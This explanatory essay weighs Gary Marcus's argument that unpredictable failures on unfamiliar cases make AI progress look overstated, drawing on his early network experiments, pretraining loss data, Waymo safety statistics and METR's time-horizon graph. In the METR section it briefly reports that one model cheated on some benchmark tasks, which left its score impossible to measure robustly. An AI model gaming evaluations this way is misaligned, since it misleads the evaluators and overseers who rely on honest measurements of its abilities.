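# Gary Marcus's argument that rare catastrophic errors make AI progress overstated

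## The argument and where it came from

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, fail unpredictably on cases unlike those examples. He concludes that impressive demonstrations make artificial intelligence look more advanced than it is.

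Three claims make up the argument:

1. Where one error can be very costly, average performance is the wrong measure. A program that is right 99 times in 100 may be excellent at sorting photographs and unusable for driving.
2. Neural networks fail on outliers, meaning situations that differ substantially from a system's training examples, and scaling does not cure this. Scaling means giving a model more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) without a change of method.
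3. Claims that human-level general AI is near are therefore overstated.

Marcus equates the outlier problem with what engineers call distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the cases a system meets in use. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that nobody who sees that this problem has no general solution can think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. This assumes that AGI requires a general solution, which critics need not grant. People also do worse on unfamiliar cases, so a machine might match human breadth with a partial solution, provided its failures were no more frequent or bizarre than ours.

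### The network that could not copy a 1

The claim about outliers goes back to a dispute in psychology. Some researchers held that the mind applies rules to symbols, much as in algebra, while others held that networks of simple units could do the same work without rules. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested the second idea on copying, one of the simplest rules.

The network had ten input units, ten output units and a hidden layer of ten units between them. Its task was to reproduce a string of ten binary digits. It learned to copy all 1,024 possible strings when Marcus trained it on the full set. But when he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed to copy the odd ones. It still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples.

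Marcus (2003) gives a four-digit version that is easier to follow in *Relations between Variables*. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself. When the next input is 1111, people answer 1111, but the network generally answers 1110.

The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard training procedure. After each example it changes the connections that feed an output unit according to two formulas:

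change in connection = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

Suppose that early in training the network receives 1110 and its last output unit gives 0.5. The target is 0, so the error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.125, and the procedure lowers every connection from an active unit into that output. The next example has the same effect, because the last digit of the target is always 0, and the unit soon gives roughly 0 for any input. The last *input* unit has been 0 in every example. Any change to its outgoing connections is multiplied by its activation, so those connections keep their random starting values. Training on the other three digits doesn't help, because the error signal for one output unit contains no term for any other. When the network receives 1111, it copies the first three digits and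 gives 0 for the fourth.

Marcus counted an input as inside the "training space" if each of its feature values had appeared somewhere in training. The string 1100 is inside, although the network has never seen it, because each of its digits has appeared in the same position before. No training example ended in 1, so 1111 is outside. More examples of the same kind would not expand the space, so by this reasoning a network could train on "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. Marcus conceded that 1110 is a perfectly reasonable answer for 1111, since the probability of a final 1 in the training data was zero, but he objected that people generalize differently.

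Jeff Elman, whose language network was one of Marcus's targets, thought the failure harmless. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, he compared it to that of cats reared without horizontal stripes, which never develop the neurons to detect them. He also showed that a network could generalize. The word "boy" never appeared as a direct object in its corpus of 1,000 sentences, yet after 10,000 training trials the network predicted it there, because "boy" had otherwise been used like "girl" and "Bob". Marcus replied that this was a different kind of problem, and the distinction seems right. Elman's network put a familiar word into a familiar category, whereas copying a new item requires an output that no earlier example has required.

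The 1998 proof covers only designs that train each connection independently, so it does not apply to later networks. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text, the basis of ChatGPT and Claude), applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying in one place can carry over to another. Copying 1111 is trivial for such a model, and it is no longer much of a test, since the training text is full of binary numbers that end in 1. The argument now rests on the empirical hypothesis that much larger systems also get worse as cases move away from their training data, in ways that are hard to foresee. Marcus says that the 1998 theory "has basically held true ever since", but the proof cannot establish that, so the evidence has to come from the newer systems.

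His preferred remedy comes from the same period. With the psychologist Steven Pinker, Marcus studied how children learn the English past tense. Irregular verbs (sing, sang) have to be memorized, and similar ones reinforce each other in memory. Regular verbs follow a rule, "add -ed", which works even on a verb that nobody has heard before. In Pinker's example, "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev", the rule applies even though the verb resembles nothing in the listener's memory. An early neural network for the past tense had no such rule, and Marcus reports that in other researchers' tests it turned the invented verb "smeeb" into "imin" and "frilg" into "freezled". Marcus and Pinker concluded that the brain uses both a similarity-driven memory and a rule. Marcus applies the same reasoning to cars, where he thinks the rule "don't run into big things" should hold for a truck lying at an angle the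 software has never encountered.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In March 2022, Marcus presented the argument to a wide audience in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had by then dominated AI for ten years.

The essay opens by comparing the stakes of errors in different uses of AI. When Marcus asked his phone for a picture of a rabbit, it found one at once because the picture resembled others that people had labelled as rabbits. The same software misses cluttered or oddly lit pictures and sometimes confuses his two children's baby photos. Those errors hardly matter, but in radiology or driving a single mistake can kill. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Six years later, Marcus wrote, no radiologist had lost a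 job to a machine. His driving example was a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the road.

Marcus next questioned the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020. These laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so the laws might measure the wrong thing. He also argued that they are only observed regularities, like the long run of improvement in computer chips, and could stop holding. He thought this might already be happening, citing research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 (the OpenAI model that had treated grape juice as deadly in one of his tests) improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

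Marcus instead wanted hybrid systems, now usually called neurosymbolic AI, that combine neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic. He argued that symbolic programs do arithmetic exactly and are easier for engineers to verify, that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and that networks alone are black boxes. His most recent evidence was a 2021 competition at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, which combined a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves. These examples show that symbolic methods can help, but they are weaker evidence that neural networks need them.

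### The dispute over the word "wall"

The essay's title drew more attention than its text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Critics have since been able to point to a great deal of progress. In March 2024, Marcus called that progress "obvious and immense" but said the essay had been about the obstacles to general intelligence. He wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that, apart from updating the examples, he would only soften the title slightly.

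His defence later became more specific. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus presented the essay as a warning about pure scaling, the idea that more data and more chips would be enough to reach AGI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he again called it "an essay about the limits of pure scaling".

This is a fair but incomplete reading of the 2022 essay. The only actual limit the essay describes is on scaling, and Marcus hedged it with "may" and "perhaps". But the title refers to deep learning, and the essay's larger thesis is that deep learning will prove "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI. New ways of training neural networks count against that thesis even if they don't affect the point about scaling.

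Evidence on scaling came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word-fragment that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next fragment.

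How loss fell between those points matters more for Marcus's argument. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without help, analysed the 13 models in the record, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

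The slow stretch in pretraining fits Marcus's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, differ little in loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looks at models whose developers publish their weights and estimates that capability at a fixed pretraining loss still rose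 about half as fast as the best such models improved overall. So a good deal of recent progress came from something other than better pretraining.

None of this shows that pretraining had reached a limit. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation of the whole curve: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the flat stretch is little evidence of what scaling would have done. The flat stretch may also be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments after GPT-4, and longer fragments are harder to predict. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that this change hid real gains, and adds that the test sample is small. Raschka wants to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside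 OpenAI can tell how much of the 2026 fall came from scale rather than better methods.

The record does rule out a lasting wall in pretraining. Loss fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, soon after the essay appeared, and it has fallen steeply in 2026. At Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, it has also come down over time, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported in December. (This is the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

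Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to symbolic tools around the language model, such as code interpreters and verification programs, and calls this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. That may well be right about coding agents. But pretraining loss, which measures the network without tools, has been improving fast, and this complicates his claim. The word "neurosymbolic" is also a problem, because if it covers any neural network that can run a program, most leading products now qualify, including those from companies that Marcus accuses of relying on scale.

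The new data do not affect one part of Marcus's 2022 objection. Loss is an average over many predictions, so it can fall while a model still fails badly in rare cases.

### Where Marcus stands now

Marcus acknowledges that the technology has improved. In May 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "a real advance", but he objected that METR's best-known graph, which shows the length of task a model can complete, is based on models succeeding only half the time.

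Marcus also thinks unreliable systems can be dangerous. On 9 September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) urged the public to stop using the technology. He considers human extinction unlikely, but worries about catastrophes from engineered pathogens, wars that AI-made disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the problem is that the systems are "too unreliable", not "too smart", and that companies have connected them to the internet anyway. He wants a pause until developers can make them trustworthy, and rejects a permanent ban. This is consistent with his scepticism about AGI, since a system can be capable enough to do great damage and still be wrong in ways its makers cannot predict.

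His commercial forecasts have a poorer record, at least on timing. He has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might prove a financial dud, and in February 2025 he told readers of *Fortune* to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". On 13 November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He thought the fall had begun, citing a 29% drop in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares over six months and a decline in Anthropic's expected value from $2 trillion to perhaps $1.5 trillion. Some of his predictions were right, including price wars and the difficulty of keeping a technical lead. But share prices are a poor test of claims about outliers, because investors can lose money on a technology that works if competition lowers its price enough, and can profit for years from one that doesn't work.

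## Driverless cars as the model case

Marcus has used driverless cars to illustrate the outlier problem since at least 2016. In an interview that year, which he quotes in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (August 2023), he said that the cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. He doubted that software used to relaxed Californian drivers would cope with New York. He also imagined a car meeting a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still work out that there are a lot of people around and it's best to wait, but the car might not be able to fit the crowd into its category for individual pedestrians.

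By 2023 Marcus granted that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but he thought edge cases, the industry's term for outliers, were no closer to being solved. California's regulator had just allowed Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run robotaxis around the clock throughout San Francisco. Five days later a robotaxi got stuck in concrete. Ten more lost contact with their control centre and stalled in a busy street.

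His other examples include a Tesla that failed to recognize a hand-held stop sign and a crash involving an overturned double trailer. In a 2024 essay, Marcus quoted Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, about the crash. Koopman said the system had not trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and "just didn't know what it was", but that a person would have seen that something big was in the road. The stop sign example is weaker evidence about robotaxis, because Tesla's driver-assistance software relies on a human driver to supervise it.

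Early driverless cars looked nearly finished, but the remaining rare cases took many more years and, by Marcus's figure, over $100 billion. He infers that language models will follow the same path, and he expected the same of automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work at Tesla, on a ride he took around Palo Alto in a Waymo car in about 2014. Karpathy says the drive was perfect and he thought the technology was very close, but "then it still took a long time". Waymo did not open a public driverless service until 2020, in Phoenix.

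Cruise soon had the kind of accident Marcus had warned about. In October 2023 it stopped driverless operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo kept operating its driverless cars, and most of the evidence about progress in the field now comes from them.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50% more than a year earlier.

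The crash rates of these cars and human drivers are hard to compare because American regulators have required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. To address this in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the companies' descriptions of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of them had to agree, and they counted the "maybe" cases against the robotaxis.

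Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. In the same urban areas, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 comparable crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The method depends on subjective judgements about sketchy descriptions, but changing a few doubtful judgements would not close the gap.

The second comparison comes from the company and covers many more miles. On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced results for 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo calculates the benchmark from police records in the counties where it operates. It raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports, and gives more weight to the districts where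 its cars drive most.

Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but the crash counts come from mandatory federal reports that anyone can download, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

Austin was the only city where the IIHS researchers found no advantage for Waymo. Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, the rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

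Restricted service areas are a more serious difficulty, because they make it unclear which human drivers are the right comparison. In the IIHS study, Waymo's San Francisco cars drove roughly within the city itself, but the human figures covered the wider urban area, including Oakland, and gave 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own benchmark for San Francisco, weighted towards the streets its cars use, is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference, and much of the rest presumably comes from the greater danger of dense city streets. Waymo's injury-crash rate was below the human rate in both comparisons, by 76% in the first and 90% in the second.

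Some differences between the two kinds of driving are harder to adjust for. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. About half of the crashed Waymos were also empty, so fewer people could be hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag don't depend on passengers, and they were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's data, so the empty cars cannot be the main explanation.

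Eric Teoh, the study's lead author, explained the gap in an interview with Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). He said the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. This would explain how a system that handles outliers poorly could still be safer overall. People often crash in situations they understand well, and a machine can avoid more of those crashes than it causes by mishandling rare cases such as overturned trailers.

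### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a very large fleet takes years to measure them. If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, that chance must be no more than 5%, so:

*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

The research organisation RAND made this calculation in 2016 using the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got about 275 million miles without a death.

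Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but not without deaths. By late August 2026 there had been three fatal collisions involving its cars, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), and the Waymo was not at fault in any of them:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver ran into an empty Waymo that was standing in traffic. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car.
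- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. The federal crash report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes the car as yielding to a pedestrian at the entrance.
- In Dallas in August 2026, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo's path, as Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

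The Dallas crash happened after the end of June, which leaves two fatal crashes within the 271 million miles. With two instead of none, the same method requires about 580 million miles. Waymo was not to blame for either crash, but some human drivers in fatal crashes are blameless too, so it would be unfair to exclude Waymo's two unless those drivers' crashes were also excluded.

A better comparison uses the human drivers in the IIHS study, because the national average includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. On city streets, those drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo was involved in two. This is encouraging, but if Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, chance alone would give two or fewer about 6% of the time.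 The estimate is also rough because Waymo's mix of cities has changed since the study. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo counts about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 its benchmark predicts. But these totals combine many versions of the software, so a rare fault in a new version might not show up for a long time.

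### Failures that crash rates miss

Marcus wrote in 2023 that no driverless car truly drove itself, because each had a safety driver on board or someone watching remotely who could help. Waymo still relies on remote staff. Hubbard reports that the company's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about once every 200 miles, or four times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile was unchanged from the previous quarter.

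These staff see video from the car, answer its questions and can suggest a path, but they do not steer. In February 2026 Waymo disclosed that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In *Advice, not control* (2026), a forum thread that xnx started, one commenter used Waymo's weekly mileage to work out that each assistant covers the equivalent of at least 14 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph, so the assistants could not secretly be doing the driving. Another pointed out that assistants mostly confirm what a car already plans to do, and that a company can adjust how readily its cars ask. How often cars stop to ask for help is therefore a poor measure of how many situations the software could not handle.

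The cars do depend on remote help, however, and this caused trouble in December 2025. A power cut in San Francisco led to a backlog of requests for help, and cars apparently blocked roads and intersections while they waited. This resembles the stalled robotaxis that Marcus described in 2023. Injury rates barely reflect such an event, although a blocked road can seriously delay an ambulance. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't rely on a shared office whose backlog can stall many of them at once.

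Waymo has also had to correct how its cars behave in fairly ordinary situations. In December 2025 it recalled its software after its robotaxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world*, says that recall followed incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix in April, and between cones marking a closed lane seven times in San Francisco in May. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that some problems persisted after a software fix.

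Sullivan objects that construction is hardly rare on highways, which is a problem for Marcus's argument as well as for Waymo. A school bus with its stop sign out is not much of an outlier either. These failures support Marcus's broader point that such systems make errors their designers did not foresee. They are weaker evidence for his explanation that the errors come from cases unlike the training data, and that explanation can't be tested if every surprising failure is counted as an outlier after the fact.

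The collision with a child in Santa Monica is harder to interpret. On 23 January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone, according to the federal accident investigator's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car was moving slowly, Bloomberg Government reported in *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). The injuries were minor. One crash is not enough to show whether a careful human driver would have avoided the child or hit the child harder.

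### Where the analogy holds

Marcus was right that self-driving would take much longer than the demonstrations suggested and that no general solution was at hand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying the cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. The company expands city by city, with preparation that a licensed human driver would not need. In Denver, employees began driving the cars in September 2025 to map the streets. Waymo later sent the cars out empty, and it plans to open to the public there before the end of 2026.

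Marcus has argued that Waymo's success in a few well-mapped cities with mostly good weather doesn't show that its approach will work generally. Results from Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes, have somewhat weakened that objection, though Denver's winters will be a harder test.

But Waymo has built a useful and apparently safer service without solving the outlier problem in general. It limited where the cars go, let them stop and ask for help, and repaired faults as they appeared. The 2023 essay treats edge cases as an obstacle the industry had to overcome before cars could drive themselves at scale. In practice, the cars had to handle edge cases well enough to do less harm than human drivers. About 100 people die on American roads every day. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds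 Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected autonomous vehicles to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the human record.

Driving also shows a gap in Marcus's objection to averages. Image-labeling accuracy can hide a disastrous error because it gives every error the same weight. Injuries per million miles, however, include the harm from any outliers the cars encountered. Such an average is a reasonable measure of safety once the cars have driven enough miles, but they have not yet driven quite enough to measure the rate of deaths.

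How well the comparison with driverless cars applies to language models depends largely on whether anyone can catch an error in time. A car has to act at once and often cannot undo the action, whereas a person can read a model's draft before sending it, and a computer can check some kinds of output, such as code. Karpathy similarly said that the gap between demonstration and product is very large where failure does too much harm, and that many jobs may not have that property. The history of driverless cars is therefore a better guide to a program that treats patients or operates machinery unsupervised than to one that drafts text for an expert to correct. An AI agent with permission to delete files or move money is more like the car than the drafting program.

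## METR's graph and the 50% success rate

METR's graph shows the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. The line has risen so steeply that forecasters use it to predict when AI will do months of work on its own.

Marcus has criticized the graph twice. In 2025 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that the time a task takes humans is an arbitrary measure of its difficulty. In May 2026 he objected to the 50% success rate on grounds of reliability, meaning how often a system gets a given kind of task right.

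### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for the first half of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours, and a computer can score every one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

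The AI model then attempts each task several times, with tools for running code, and passes or fails. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

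A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell these groups apart in advance would get far better than 50% reliability. Marcus argues that people often can't, because the failures are hard to foresee.

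### From four minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set and found faster growth in recent years, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimates for individual models are much less certain:

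| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR put the model's horizon at at least 16 hours and warned that the task set could not reliably measure anything longer.

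METR had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

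The models did less well on the update's tests of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Davis praised METR's tasks and the caution of its technical paper, but objected to the graph's vertical axis. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, so they thought one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. They also asked where songwriting would go on the axis, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an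 afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah". Finally, they pointed out that software might not be typical of other work, a qualification that METR included in its paper but left out of its tweets.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, replied in the comments on the post. She agreed that one could construct a set of tasks to give almost any time horizon. But she argued that in any reasonably diverse set of research and engineering tasks, the ones that take people longer are also harder for models. If all you know about two coding tasks is that one took a person a minute and the other eight hours, she said, you should be very confident that the model is more likely to complete the first. She also thought the trend was more meaningful than any single value. Davis answered that he had no better axis to suggest, because he did not think progress in computing could be measured on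 a single scale.

Later work on software tasks mostly supports Barnes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

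Difficulty doesn't rise evenly along the graph's time axis, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans take over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

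Outside software, Marcus and Davis have the better case. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons varied. For tasks that involve reading a screen and clicking, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The claim that "AI can now do 16-hour tasks" is therefore true only of a particular kind of task.

### What 50% success is worth

Marcus wrote the May 2026 essay in response to alarm about the Mythos result. He argued that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance". He noted that the 80% version of the graph looked much less dramatic and that no data existed for 95% or 99%. He also thought it misleading to look only at jobs that take a day or two, when a software engineer may oversee projects that last for months.

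Whether 50% is a low bar depends on how hard the model's work is to check. Suppose a model can do half of a set of 16-hour tasks, and a person needs one hour per task to write the instructions and inspect the result. Handing over ten tasks takes ten hours of the person's time and saves 80 hours of work. The result is much less favorable if checking takes as long as doing the work, or if a failure does damage before anyone notices it.

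METR accepts that a 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main authors, gave this warning in a note METR published in January 2026. He wrote that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. He added that when a better model needs half as many interventions, each one may take more work, since the remaining failures are more complex.

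### Extending the curve to 99%

The logistic curve implies a horizon for any success rate *p*, by a formula that METR (2026) gave in a March review of its statistical assumptions:

horizon at *p* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^(1/*β*)

GPT-5 is a good example because METR published its horizons at two success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 80% the fraction (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* is 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/*β*), and 1/*β* is about 1.23. The fraction is 1/19 at 95% and 1/99 at 99%, which gives the remaining values for GPT-5. The last column starts from 16 hours for Mythos and assumes the same slope.

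| Success rate | GPT-5 | Mythos Preview, if its slope is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 16 h |
| 80% | 25 min | about 3 h |
| 95% | about 4 min | about 26 min |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 3½ min |

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days might therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes. This is the strongest version of Marcus's point, but it rests on extrapolation. METR measured the 50% values and fitted GPT-5's 80% value from the same results, but nobody has measured the other values.

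The formula also shows why low reliability is compatible with fast progress. If the slope stays the same, the horizon at each success rate is a fixed multiple of *h*, so when the 50% horizon doubles, the 99% horizon doubles too. With GPT-5's slope, the 99% horizon is about eight doublings behind the 50% horizon, a lag of less than three years if horizons double every four months and nearly five years if they double every seven. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar, and expects the same at higher success rates.

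The slope may not stay the same, however. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, a much larger gap than GPT-5's. METR attributes part of this gap to models occasionally failing very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, while the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Fitting other reasonable curves also raises the 80% horizon of recent models, by up to 100%, so the published 80% figures may well be too low.

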